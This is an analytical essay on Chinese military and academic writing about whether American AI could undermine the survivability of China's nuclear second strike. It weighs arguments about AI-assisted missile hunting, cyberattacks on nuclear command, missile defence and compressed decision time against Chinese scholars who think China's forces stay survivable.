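# Chinese Strategic Writing on AI and the Survivability of China's Nuclear Deterrent

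## China's nuclear deterrent and the question AI raises

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for most of that time it has kept very few of them. It can therefore deter a nuclear attack only if its enemies believe that some of its weapons would survive and reach their targets in response. For about a decade, Chinese military officers and academics have asked in print whether American artificial intelligence (AI) could make such retaliation doubtful, either by finding the missiles and submarines that China hides or by cutting the links through which its leaders would order a launch. Their answers bear on a mostly Western debate about what Beijing would do if the United States pulled far ahead in AI.

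### What survives a first attack

A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive a first attack. Survivability is the likelihood that a first attack would leave enough weapons, and the means to command them, for a second strike. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities.

Suppose one country has 100 hidden missile launchers and another has 1,000, each with one warhead. An enemy can find and destroy 90 per cent of either force, leaving the small country with 10 missiles and the large one with 100. Either number would probably be enough to deter, since few governments would accept losing ten cities for any gain. If better sensors raise the share the enemy can destroy to 98 per cent for both forces, the small country has 2 missiles left and the large one has 20. If the enemy also has defences that can stop five incoming missiles, the small country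 can no longer retaliate, while 15 of the large country's missiles still get through.

An enemy weighing a first strike also cares about the odds of destroying every launcher. If each of 100 launchers has an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that all are destroyed is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. If each launcher's chance of surviving falls to 2 per cent, the chance of losing all 100 rises to 13 per cent, at which a reckless government might consider striking. With 1,000 launchers and the same 2 per cent chance, it is still below one in 500 million. Assuming independence makes the defender look safer than it is, though, because launchers of one type share radios, routines and camouflage, so a habit that gives away one may give away the rest. An attacker with plenty of warheads can also aim several at each target when the targets are few.

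Li Bin, a Chinese arms control expert with a technical background, argues in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* that an American first strike would destroy most of China's weapons, so the United States would need only a few interceptors to stop the rest. After China acquired long-range weapons in the 1980s, it had so few that it relied on what Li calls "quantitative ambiguity," keeping the number secret so that no attacker could be confident of having destroyed them all. As American detection improved, secrecy was no longer enough, and China developed mobile missiles on land and at sea. Li says the United States responded by improving its tracking of Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific and by trying to track mobile missiles from space.

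AI could matter most in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the military term for finding and tracking targets. A mobile launcher, a truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile, survives by moving and hiding. In satellite images it is one vehicle among a great many, and the clues to its position may be scattered across more images, radar returns and intercepted signals than human analysts can read in time. Software that reads them faster would help an attacker find the launcher even if nobody connected AI to a nuclear weapon. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) made this point in a 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation, arguing that better ISR and targeting for conventional weapons could by itself threaten a country's second-strike capability.

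The two researchers think the threat is greater for some countries than for others. Even an attacker that could find its targets would need a great many weapons to destroy hardened and dispersed forces. So they expect large, varied arsenals to stay relatively secure for now, while smaller and less varied ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. China fits neither description well, because it has many more weapons than those three countries and far fewer than the United States. The researchers think worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

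### China's forces in 2026

China has about 620 nuclear warheads, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the latest in a series of estimates from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington. It had about 290 in 2019, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates Russia's military stockpile at about 4,400 warheads. The American stockpile is about 3,700, according to the current version of the worldwide table in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement would bring the totals to 5,420 for Russia and 5,042 for the United States, but neither country could readily use them.

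On these numbers the United States has about six warheads for every Chinese one, and Russia about seven. The gap in weapons ready for use is far wider. The United States and Russia each have between 1,700 and 1,800 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases. China has perhaps 34 with its operational forces and keeps the rest in storage, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. They also estimate that China now has more launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than either of the other two countries, though it has built launchers faster than it has filled them.

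All estimates of China's nuclear arsenal are uncertain because China has never published its size. Kristensen's team works from satellite images, military parades, Chinese documents and statements by other governments. The US Defense Department put the stockpile in the "low 600s" in its 2025 report. Kristensen's team can reach a number that high only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos that may not all contain missiles. The department also expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

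The table groups the figures that the team published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

| Part of the force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Older type of silo missile (DF-5) | 23 | 71 |
| Missiles for the new silo fields (DF-31B) | 320 | 150 |
| Mobile launchers, intercontinental range (DF-31A/AG, DF-41) | 132 | 188 |
| Mobile launchers, intermediate range (DF-26) | 300 | 100 |
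| Missiles on six submarines (JL-3) | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers (H-6N) | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads made for launchers still entering service | – | 19 |
| Total | 867 | 620 |

Silos are the newest part of China's deterrent and the easiest to find. Since 2020 China has dug 320 of them, about three kilometres apart, in three fields in its northern deserts, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin. Anyone with commercial satellite images can find them, so AI adds little to the search. The silos are protected by being deep inland, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, and an attacker who cannot tell a full silo from an empty one has to use warheads on both. The number of full silos is disputed. The Defense Department says that China has probably loaded more than 100. Kristensen's team examined images from several commercial companies and saw no widespread loading, though they note that this does not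 prove that none took place. There were also doubts about whether the silos worked. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that, because of corruption, silo lids would not open properly. That spring the team saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, which they think probably hid repairs.

A better search would matter more for the mobile launchers. The 132 trucks that carry intercontinental missiles hold more warheads than the new silos, and most of their missiles can reach most of the continental United States. China has been replacing or supplementing older trucks with a version that performs better off-road. It can also shelter launchers in tunnels spread across large mountain areas. Because of those tunnels, Kristensen and colleagues judge that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles.

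The 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, raise a separate difficulty because the missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The team assumes that about a third of the launchers have a nuclear role. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have strong reasons to hunt DF-26s, which can hit its bases on Guam. It would then also be hunting part of China's nuclear force, even if unintentionally.

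China has six SSBNs, nuclear-powered submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles. Each has 12 launch tubes, and all six are based on Hainan Island in the far south. For the United States and Russia, submarines are the classic safeguard against a first strike because they are hard to find in the ocean. China's are a weaker safeguard, partly because they are noisy. Kristensen and colleagues cite one estimate that the first boats of this class were a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian ones, though later boats are probably quieter. Their new JL-3 missile flies roughly 10,000 kilometres, enough to reach the northwestern United States from China's northern waters but not from the South China Sea, where the submarines are based. In a war, China would probably keep them close to home, protected by its own ships and aircraft. That would make them harder to attack but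 give an enemy less sea to search. A quieter class, the Type 096, is behind schedule.

The bombers matter little here, since they lack the range to reach the American mainland.

Storage is the last element. China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from the missiles, some at regional depots and some in a hardened central facility in the Qinling mountains. In a crisis the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, would raise the alert level in stages, and crews would fit the warheads and disperse. Kristensen's team consider a surprise attack unlikely and expect that a period of rising tension would leave time for these steps. The deterrent therefore depends on orders reaching the crews. Leaders receive warning and order a launch through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Missiles that survive a first strike do not deter an enemy if their crews cannot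 receive orders, so an enemy could also try to blunt a second strike by attacking radars, satellites and communication lines.

### No first use, warning and stability

China says it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper that the State Council Information Office published in November 2025, repeats this no-first-use policy. But Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones. AI-assisted hunting of mobile missiles would make such an attack more practical.

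A country that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them after sensors detect the attack but before it lands, which is called launch on warning. The Chinese version is "early warning counterstrike" (预警反击), and the U.S. Defense Department believes that China is moving towards it. China had probably put five early-warning satellites in orbit by early 2025, and its missile forces rehearse the procedure. In a November 2021 exercise, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch from where they stood instead of the standard evacuation.

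Kristensen and colleagues warn against reading too much into this evidence. The reports of the exercise did not specify whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles, and silos and satellites could equally serve a country that only wants the option of dispersing and firing quickly in a crisis. Launch on warning is also compatible with no first use, at least in principle, because the enemy has already fired. But a country that fires on warning can start a nuclear war over a false alarm from a faulty sensor, a risk it would avoid by waiting for the explosions before retaliating.

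Strategic stability, in its narrow sense, means that neither side gains by striking first (crisis stability) or by building more weapons (arms-race stability). Better counterforce can damage both. SIPRI's researchers describe how a government that fears losing its forces comes under pressure to use them early in a crisis, and this pressure comes from its beliefs about the enemy's sensors, which it may overestimate. Over a longer period, the same fear is a reason to build more missiles.

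Li Bin divides Chinese writers into two schools by how they use the term "strategic stability". He belongs to the school that keeps to the narrow sense, as do military scholars such as Lu Yin. The other school, in which he places Men Honghua of Tongji University, uses the term to mean overall stability between nations, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. Li thinks this usage has the wider influence among foreign policy practitioners. When a Chinese diplomat complains that Washington is undermining strategic stability, the complaint may be about missile defences or about the relationship in general.

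Fear of losing its nuclear deterrent could in principle lead China to launch either a pre-emptive or a preventive attack, and the rest of the subject depends on distinguishing the two. A government launches a pre-emptive attack when it believes an enemy is about to attack. If Chinese leaders saw what looked like final American preparations for a strike on their missiles and fired first, that would be pre-emption, and it would break China's no-first-use pledge. A preventive attack is meant to stop a future shift in power when no attack is imminent. Bombing an American data centre because the AI under development there might one day make China defenceless would be prevention. A government considering pre-emption thinks it has hours or less to act, while one considering prevention may have years to try something else.

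### The Chinese sources and the prediction about AGI

Outsiders study Chinese thinking on AI and nuclear deterrence through several kinds of publication. The most official are government white papers. The November 2025 white paper is the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). That white paper is also the first to give a chapter to emerging fields, including AI, according to Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. Other sources include *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military; books and articles by officers at military universities; and specialist journals such as *Strategic Decision Research* and *Military Digest*, which have published the pieces on AI in war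 that Yuan (2026) cites. Civilian academics and think tank researchers also write on the subject. Ding and Jiang (2025), who wrote *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, are at two universities in Shanghai. Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies wrote a 2025 article on AI in nuclear command that the Jamestown Foundation has described. These authors do not carry equal weight, and many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy, according to Tong Zhao, a specialist quoted by Semafor.

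Most of this discussion so far has been about AI built for particular jobs, such as finding missile trucks in satellite images. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The Chinese term for it, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, so a Chinese writer who uses it may mean something much more modest than an American reader would assume.

Some Western writers predict that Beijing would escalate to sabotage or even military attack rather than let the United States get far ahead in AGI. They reason that such a lead could allow Washington to disarm China, and that Chinese leaders would rather risk war than accept that vulnerability.

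Whether they are right depends on three questions. The first is whether AI can defeat China's nuclear forces. If it cannot, Chinese leaders have less reason to take desperate risks, although they might be just as likely to take them if they wrongly believed it could. The second is whether the published texts show what those leaders think, or only what officers and professors think. The third is how China behaved when its deterrent was weaker than it is now.

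## The view that American AI threatens China's ability to retaliate

Chinese writers who hold this view describe several improvements in finding targets, destroying them, disrupting orders and intercepting missiles, each of which reduces what China could fire back. They seldom imagine a single breakthrough that exposes every missile at once. Ding and Jiang make the fullest case in their 2025 article, and most of the other writers develop one part of it.

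### From better sensors to a motive for attack

Ding and Jiang start from the narrow definition of strategic stability and argue that AI makes American strike weapons faster, more accurate and better at getting past defences. They argue that it also makes Chinese launch sites and submarines easier to find and destroy, and American missile defences better at stopping the missiles that survive. In their view, this shifts the balance between offence and defence towards the United States and gives Washington a stronger motive to strike first. For this last step they cite a 1998 article on offence, defence and the causes of war by the American political scientist Stephen Van Evera.

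Ding and Jiang chose the narrow definition of stability deliberately. Cai and Dai (2022), in *The Impact Path of Artificial Intelligence on Shaping the Composite Strategic Stability*, had modelled AI's effect on a much broader kind of stability that also includes trade, political trust and crisis management. Ding and Jiang borrow that article's classification of the field but find the broad theory too loose. They also point out that nearly everyone who uses it still puts nuclear weapons at the centre.

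They give no numbers, but an example shows why the effects matter more in combination. Suppose 10 Chinese missiles would survive an American attack and defences would stop 3 of them, so that 7 arrive. Better sensors alone might cut the survivors to 5, so that 2 arrive. Better defences alone might stop 5 of the 10 survivors, so that 5 arrive. With both improvements, none arrive. An American planner might dismiss either improvement alone but take the two together seriously, and a cautious Chinese planner would have to assume that both are coming.

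The argument is weakest at its last step, explaining why the United States would strike first. Even a government that could destroy or intercept all of an enemy's missiles would need a reason to start a nuclear war, and the only one Ding and Jiang offer is Washington's wish to preserve its military superiority and hegemony. They describe no crisis in which an American president would want to attack. Their term for the attack, 先发制人核打击, is usually translated as "pre-emptive nuclear strike", but they use it for any nuclear first strike, whether or not the target was about to attack.

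### Finding launchers and submarines

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had described the danger to mobile missiles several years earlier in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, an essay in the SIPRI collection *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman, 2019). She argued that AI could improve surveillance, automatic target recognition and weapon guidance in the last moments of flight, which together could seriously weaken the survivability of nuclear forces. She thought China and Russia would suffer most because they rely mainly on mobile intercontinental missiles, but added that the technology remained extremely difficult to develop.

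She also thought that AI could help an attacker assess how likely its opponent was to retaliate and how destructive the retaliation would be, giving the side with better AI more options. This matters for China, which long protected itself by keeping the size of its arsenal secret. An attacker that can estimate the surviving force to within a few warheads is much less uncertain about the retaliation it would face, even if it cannot find every launcher.

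Ding and Jiang describe the search in more detail. They expect AI to sort images and signals, recognise silos and other nuclear sites, detect unusual activity, and then help the United States predict the movements of launch platforms, track them and target them. Nearly all their evidence comes from American and British news reports, trade magazines and scholarship, and its quality varies widely.

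Ding and Jiang cite, for instance, a 2017 Popular Mechanics article about University of Missouri researchers who trained software to spot suspected Chinese air-defence missile sites in satellite images. Fixed sites are easier to find than mobile missiles. They also state as fact that the United States uses RQ-170 stealth drones to drop sensors secretly, and that a computer system turns the readings into constantly updated pictures of where mobile missiles are and how they patrol. Their source is a 2015 article by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, published two years before the Pentagon set up Project Maven, a programme for analysing video automatically. Ding and Jiang treat Maven as the point at which American military AI sped up.

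Two other items are more directly relevant. In 2018 Reuters reported on a secret Pentagon programme that used AI to look for hidden nuclear missiles. In 2021 The Times of London described the Global Information Dominance Experiments, in which the Pentagon used AI to combine and analyse data in real time. According to Ding and Jiang, these experiments included predicting the next moves of submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads.

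The reports are good evidence that the United States wants to use AI to find mobile missiles and has worked on doing so. Ding and Jiang give no success rate from any of them, and the most recent is now five years old. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, lists newer Chinese studies, including a long 2025 article by Yang Nan on America's AI arms posture. But when Yuan sums up how American surveillance could expose China's launchers and submarines, he cites Ding and Jiang.

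Some Chinese authors go further than Ding and Jiang in describing what a successful search would allow. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) collects and translates passages from dozens of Chinese publications. In one, the writer says that a technologically advanced country could use AI to find, identify, follow and destroy an opponent's mobile and concealed launchers. Such a country could hope to eliminate the opponent's nuclear force in a single blow (一击即中) and to limit the damage to itself if a nuclear crisis got out of hand.

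Chinese writers worry that underwater drones could threaten the country's missile submarines. Jamestown's survey of Chinese writing describes a scheme in which cheap uncrewed vehicles watch the narrow passages that a submarine must use to reach its patrol area. They follow any submarine they detect and could keep it out of particular waters. In December 2024, an expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing said this matters more for China than for the other nuclear powers because they have more and better submarines.

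The same technology also appeals to Chinese planners as a weapon. Jamestown's survey presents the drones partly as something China could build in large numbers. Yuan quotes a recent study that says Beijing has already placed sensors in the oceans and in space, and eventually aims to track American submarines around the world. Chinese analysts who expect China to achieve this have some reason to think the United States could do it first.

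### Attacks on nuclear command

In an October 2021 article that Jamestown summarises, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, warned that cyberattacks using AI could "paralyse" (瘫痪) nuclear weapons systems. The victim would have very little time to detect the intrusion, identify the attacker and issue a warning, which the analysts thought would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. The pressure would be greatest for a country that plans to launch on warning, presumably because its leaders could not tell whether a radar failure was a technical fault or the start of an attack.

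Other Chinese analysts in the same survey say AI would help the intruder because autonomous programs can search large systems for weaknesses, including unreported flaws, and malicious software can rewrite its own code to avoid detection. They also worry that terrorists or a third government could use "smart intrusions" (智能入侵) to turn two nuclear powers against each other. As a precedent, they cite the Bush and Obama administrations' cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear weapons programme.

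One writer in Su and Yuan's collection calls the combination of AI, cyber weapons and nuclear weapons a "new trinity", a play on the nuclear triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The writer argues that autonomous software could conceal its own weaknesses while searching for the enemy's, and that a more advanced country could attack first and avoid retaliation. The writer also concedes that similar software would help a country protect its nuclear command and restore it after an attack. The passages don't show whether the offensive or defensive effect would be greater, and this is hard to judge from outside.

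Liu and Li (2024) make a different argument in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, a study of the growing role of AI in American military strategy. They expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence because it spreads easily and is hard to trace. A threat to retaliate is weaker if the victim cannot identify the attacker.

China would create further weaknesses by putting AI into its own command system. Zhang Gaosheng's April 2025 article in The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, was mainly about this danger. He thought that greater dependence on AI in nuclear systems would increase the risks of miscalculation, technical vulnerability and unintended escalation. An enemy could cause such a system to produce wrong conclusions without breaking into it. Jamestown cites a 2021 article in PLA Daily on how an adversary could do this by deliberately revealing some information and hiding the rest. The analysts from the National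 University of Defense Technology also worried about faked videos of senior leaders, which an enemy might pass to another country's intelligence service.

Cyberattacks on Chinese command play almost no part in Ding and Jiang's own argument. Their discussion of nuclear command is nearly always about the American system and what it might do by mistake.

### Conventional weapons and drone swarms

Chinese concern about non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces predates concern about AI. In 2018 Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University wrote that long-range precision weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. Chinese specialists call such arms "non-nuclear strategic weapons" (非核战略武器). In the passages that Su and Yuan translate, AI adds the ability to find and hit targets in one operation. An uncrewed aircraft that discovers a hidden launcher could attack it before the crew had time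 to move. Better data analysis would also help precision weapons destroy the communication links that nuclear forces depend on.

A PLA Daily article of 20 July 2021 applied the idea to drone swarms. In Jamestown's account, a swarm could get through several layers of air defence and hit China's missiles, command posts and early-warning systems before China could launch a nuclear counterattack. It might do this even if each drone carried little explosive, since disabling a radar takes far less force than breaking open a silo.

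Cai argues that conventional attacks could be more dangerous than nuclear ones because leaders threaten to use conventional weapons more readily. A leader might therefore actually threaten a nuclear force with an AI-assisted conventional attack. In a crisis, such a threat would put the opponent under enormous pressure. The opponent might give in, but it might also use nuclear weapons before losing them, after a partly successful attack, or by accident. Much of this reasoning is also American. Cai draws on Paul Bracken of Yale University for the idea that the line between conventional and nuclear war is blurring, and on a 2016 article by James Holmes for the possibility that conventional munitions could destroy hardened silos.

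China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first makes this difficulty acute. If American conventional missiles began to destroy Chinese launchers, Beijing would have to choose between accepting the loss of part of its deterrent and breaking the pledge. Chinese authors disagree about how likely this is. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, a study of AI's influence on the form of war, Jia and Wang (2020) concluded that AI strengthens conventional deterrence without disturbing the stability that rests on nuclear weapons.

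### Missile defence and American strike weapons

Missile defence most threatens a country's ability to retaliate when few of its missiles survive a first strike. Ding and Jiang report that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency is applying machine learning to testing, command, detecting and tracking targets, and telling real warheads from other objects, which may be the hardest of these tasks. One of Su and Yuan's Chinese authors expects deep learning to help defences track incoming missiles and decide which to shoot at first. In a table of AI's nuclear uses, Cai lists lower confidence in a second strike as the likely result of better missile defence.

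The evidence that such improvements have already happened is weak. Ding and Jiang rely on a 2021 Pentagon article whose title refers only to AI's "potential" in missile defence. Their one working example is Pathfinder, which the American and Canadian air-defence commands use to analyse data from radars in the far north. They say it has proved able to detect and track small drones, and that planned upgrades will help with bombers and cruise missiles. But China would use ballistic missiles to retaliate against the American mainland, and defending against those is a different problem.

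Ding and Jiang have even weaker evidence that American strike weapons are improving. They cite a mock dogfight in May 2024 in which AI flew an F-16 with the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, aboard. The new B-21 bomber may be able to fly without a crew, and since it can carry nuclear weapons, they do not rule out an uncrewed nuclear strike. In 2021 a drone tanker refuelled an F/A-18F, a fighter that they say might carry nuclear warheads. These are signs that American military aviation is becoming more automated, but it is hard to see how they would affect missiles in tunnels in central China.

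Two of Ding and Jiang's examples, at least as they describe them, do not involve AI. One is a new warhead component that increases the damage by timing the explosion more precisely. The other is an upgrade to the data storage and memory of an American nuclear command system, for which one of their sources is a trade report from 2013. Chinese planners may be right to worry that more precise timing endangers their silos. But Ding and Jiang count ordinary modernisation as AI, which makes the AI threat look larger and more advanced than their sources support.

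### Less time to decide

In Ding and Jiang's second route to nuclear war, the war can start without anyone wanting it. They argue that as weapons and sensors speed up, commanders will have to hand more judgement to machines. They cite a 2020 Aviation Week article reporting that a team at Carnegie Mellon University used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They do not say what kind of decision this was. If it was about where to aim artillery, for example, the result would have little relevance to nuclear command.

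They acknowledge that Washington promises to keep a human "in the loop" for any nuclear launch, but they doubt that this will mean much in practice. They argue that people under pressure tend to accept a computer's recommendations, stop checking them, and assume that a new system still has the old one's safeguards. Their example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to choose suspected targets in Gaza. Its operators told +972 Magazine that they did little more than approve its output.

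The recommendations themselves might be wrong. Ding and Jiang note that designers have very little data for training an AI for nuclear decisions. The system might fail to tell an attack on conventional forces from an attack on nuclear ones when both use the same bases. An enemy could feed it false radar signals. They add that Americans who design such a system during a rivalry will build in the assumption that China is hostile, which would make the system much more likely to recommend attack. They cite nothing for this last claim, which reads more like a suspicion about American designers than a finding about software.

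Chinese officials have voiced a related complaint. In March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, about American operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang criticised the unrestricted military use of AI, warned against letting it have too much influence on decisions in war, and spoke of ethics and loss of control. Tencent News published his remarks as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*.

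AI could also give leaders more time. Some of the Chinese scholars in Jamestown's survey expect it to screen early-warning data quickly and tell false alarms from real ones. Ding and Jiang themselves want China to improve its warning systems for this reason. But an author translated by Su and Yuan fears that people will struggle to intervene when an automated system raises a false alarm. Researchers at Tsinghua University still treat the matter as open. In CISS's July podcast, *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they ask whether shorter decision cycles and more visible military operations will strengthen or erode stability.

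### "Unilateral assured destruction"

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, a condition called mutual assured destruction. Chinese authors fear that it will give way to "unilateral assured destruction" (单方面确保摧毁), in which only one side could do so.

The origin of the phrase is unclear. Jamestown credits it to the PLA Daily article of 20 July 2021 on drone swarms. Yuan cites a PLA Daily article of the same date, "Artificial Intelligence: A Key Variable for Global Strategic Stability", by Xu Lin, Lo Bingchi and Fan Huafeng. But Jamestown's footnote for the drone-swarm article points to a 2022 study of military AI by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun. Su and Yuan also quote the phrase, which they translate as "unilateral guaranteed destruction", in a longer passage about machine learning. If Jamestown's attribution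 is right, PLA Daily used the phrase before Zhang and Du did, though someone else may have used it even earlier.

The fullest explanation of the idea is in a passage in Su and Yuan. Its author argues that AI could make it much easier to disarm a nuclear power with conventional weapons, and that even a country without nuclear weapons might gain this ability. Rivals who had accepted that each could destroy the other would start to exploit each other's weaknesses. The author doubts that a country with this ability would necessarily use it. Some governments would want it only as a bargaining chip, but the author thinks even this would damage stability.

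This fear is more plausible than the one in Ding and Jiang's chain because it does not depend on an American president choosing nuclear war. Washington could gain a good deal from a small chance of disarming China. For example, it could take a harder line in a dispute over Taiwan, expecting Beijing to back down first.

### Why doubt might be enough

Several Chinese authors think AI could do this damage even if it does not work very well. In another passage that Su and Yuan translate, the writer says AI does not have to destroy the basis of deterrence, because "it is enough to weaken the credibility of nuclear strikes and retaliation". Leaders who doubt their ability to retaliate, and have only minutes to decide, come under more pressure to strike first. Or they build more dangerous weapons to make up for what they have lost, and the resulting arms race pushes countries to deploy AI systems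 that are not yet safe.

For a force of about 100 launchers, a modest difference in how well the enemy can search for them may determine whether the deterrent is safe or close to failing. A Chinese leader who does not know how good American sensors are cannot tell whether China's deterrent is safe, even if American engineers know that their system does not work.

Deterrence weakens if American leaders come to believe that China could not retaliate, while the pressure on Chinese leaders to fire early depends on what they believe American sensors can do. The worst case is probably an American system that both governments overrate. If only the Americans knew that the system was unreliable, they would have no extra reason to attack, but Chinese leaders would still be frightened.

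Ding and Jiang reach a similar conclusion using the arms control scholar Li Bin's principle that governments arm in response to the threat they perceive, which may differ from the threat they face. Inspection is the usual remedy for exaggerated fear, but they explain why it works badly for AI. Inspectors can count silos and visit test sites, but military software can be kept in ordinary computing centres, and companies update it often. Even inspectors with full access might not understand what a model had learned or how it would behave. So China has no obvious way to confirm that an American system for finding missiles is as poor as American officials might claim.

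Cai calls a related problem the "psychological anxiety effect". Governments that fear being overtaken in AI pursue an advantage over their rivals instead of stability, which would serve them better, and each side's effort makes the other more suspicious. She is less pessimistic about how long a lead would last, because she thinks a developing country in the age of AI may match a new technology within a year or two. When Britain launched the First Opium War in 1839, by contrast, China was an agricultural society and decades, if not centuries, behind.

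She cites a 2018 report by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, an American research organisation, to show that China and Russia seem to believe the United States is using AI to threaten their nuclear forces. This is an odd source for a Chinese scholar to use as evidence of what China thinks. She also takes from it the prediction that AI is likely to upset the nuclear balance by 2040, and the table in which she lists missile defence draws on talks by two foreign speakers at a workshop in Beijing. Su and Yuan found two PLA analysts who followed a 2019 article by the scholar James Johnson when they listed the ways AI could affect nuclear forces.

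The fear can still be sincere when it is borrowed, since Chinese officers would be foolish to ignore American specialists who write that the United States may be able to find China's missiles. But because of this borrowing, the Chinese articles add little independent evidence that the technology works. The idea may also look widely held in both countries because the same few American studies are cited repeatedly.

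### Who strikes first

In Ding and Jiang's article, the United States strikes first. Neither they nor Cai recommend that China strike first, and Jamestown's survey includes no one else who does. Ding and Jiang want China to build up its own military AI while seeking international rules and talks with Washington. They also suggest that China press the nuclear powers to give up launch on warning, because of the danger of a false alarm. In *从冷战经验到大国竞争* (2025), an article on American nuclear strategy, Ge, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, recommends that China have its own "assured destruction" capability.

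Some authors expect fear to drive countries towards using nuclear weapons first. The writer who thinks doubt is enough to weaken deterrence describes this pressure as one that any nuclear power could face. Huang (2020), in *智能武器*, an article on intelligent weapons and the struggle for international power, is more specific. He expects countries that lead in AI to be readier to use strategic nuclear weapons, or threaten to, in order to gain an overall advantage. He also expects that a country facing defeat in a war fought with AI may turn to tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, to regain the initiative in one area. Huang is making a prediction about states in general, and he treats it as a danger. If China were the losing country, acting as he predicts would mean abandoning no first use during a war, rather than in peacetime because an American laboratory was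 pulling ahead.

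## The view that China's forces can stay survivable

Some Chinese scholars expect AI to change conventional war a great deal but nuclear deterrence very little. The fullest case for this is a 2020 article in the *Journal of International Studies* (国际政治研究) by Jia Zifang, then a lecturer at China Foreign Affairs University, and Wang Dong, then an associate professor at Peking University. They think social scientists overrate AI by generalising from a few spectacular cases, such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. They see AI as an "enabler" (赋能器) that makes existing weapons and sensors work better but leaves them subject to the same limits of distance and energy.

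### Silos, mountains and open ocean

Jia and Wang find such limits at every stage of an attack on nuclear forces, starting with the search. AI can only interpret what a sensor picks up. Their example is hypersonic weapons, which fly very fast and can manoeuvre. Existing American radars and satellites could not detect Chinese hypersonic weapons that flew low, reflected little radar and gave off little heat, so better software would have nothing to analyse. The example concerns weapons in flight, but the same is true of a truck inside a mountain. Jia and Wang also expect the searcher to run short of data and to face deliberate deception. For this they cite the same RAND report by Geist and Lohn that Cai used to show that China and Russia feel threatened.

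Jia and Wang argue that even if drones found a hardened silo, they could not break it open with conventional warheads. A nuclear-armed drone would be less effective than an ordinary ballistic missile, partly because of its short range. Mobile launchers can shelter in mountain tunnels deep inland, where drones would struggle to find and destroy all of them. Underwater drones are too few to find and sink every missile submarine. The argument doesn't require every launcher to be safe, because an attacker who missed even a few could still lose cities.

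They are equally doubtful about missile defence. A drone swarm could in theory shoot down a missile while it was still climbing, but the swarm would have to be near the launch site, and getting there would be as hard as attacking the launcher. Later in its flight the missile moves too fast for drones. AI could help existing interceptors pick out their targets, but it would not make the interceptors cheaper or the whole system reliable.

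Jia and Wang conclude that the great powers can all still retaliate, so none of them has a reason to strike first or to change its nuclear strategy because of AI. A country that is confident it can retaliate has no need to launch on warning. Its leaders could take more time to decide, which would remove much of the danger that other Chinese authors see in faster decisions.

This is a good answer to the fear of drone swarms, but it is less reassuring about other kinds of attack. American ballistic missiles threaten China's silos with or without AI, and China has dug nearly all of those silos since 2020. If a satellite found a mobile launcher, a long-range missile could hit it, so the short range of drones would not keep the launcher safe. Jia and Wang also give no source for their claim about silos. Qi (2021), another Peking University scholar, says the opposite in *‘Smart’ warfare and China–U.S.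 stability*, arguing that AI could enable conventional weapons to knock out even hardened silos. But Qi's source is the 2016 article by Holmes that Cai also cites, so neither side offers much engineering evidence.

A larger gap is that Jia and Wang never consider what would happen to retaliation if an enemy destroyed the command centres and radars that China's nuclear forces depend on. In the part of their article on conventional war, they argue that AI-guided swarms will be very good at destroying command centres and radar stations. They add that no swarm can replace a big ground radar, which needs a lot of power and a large antenna.

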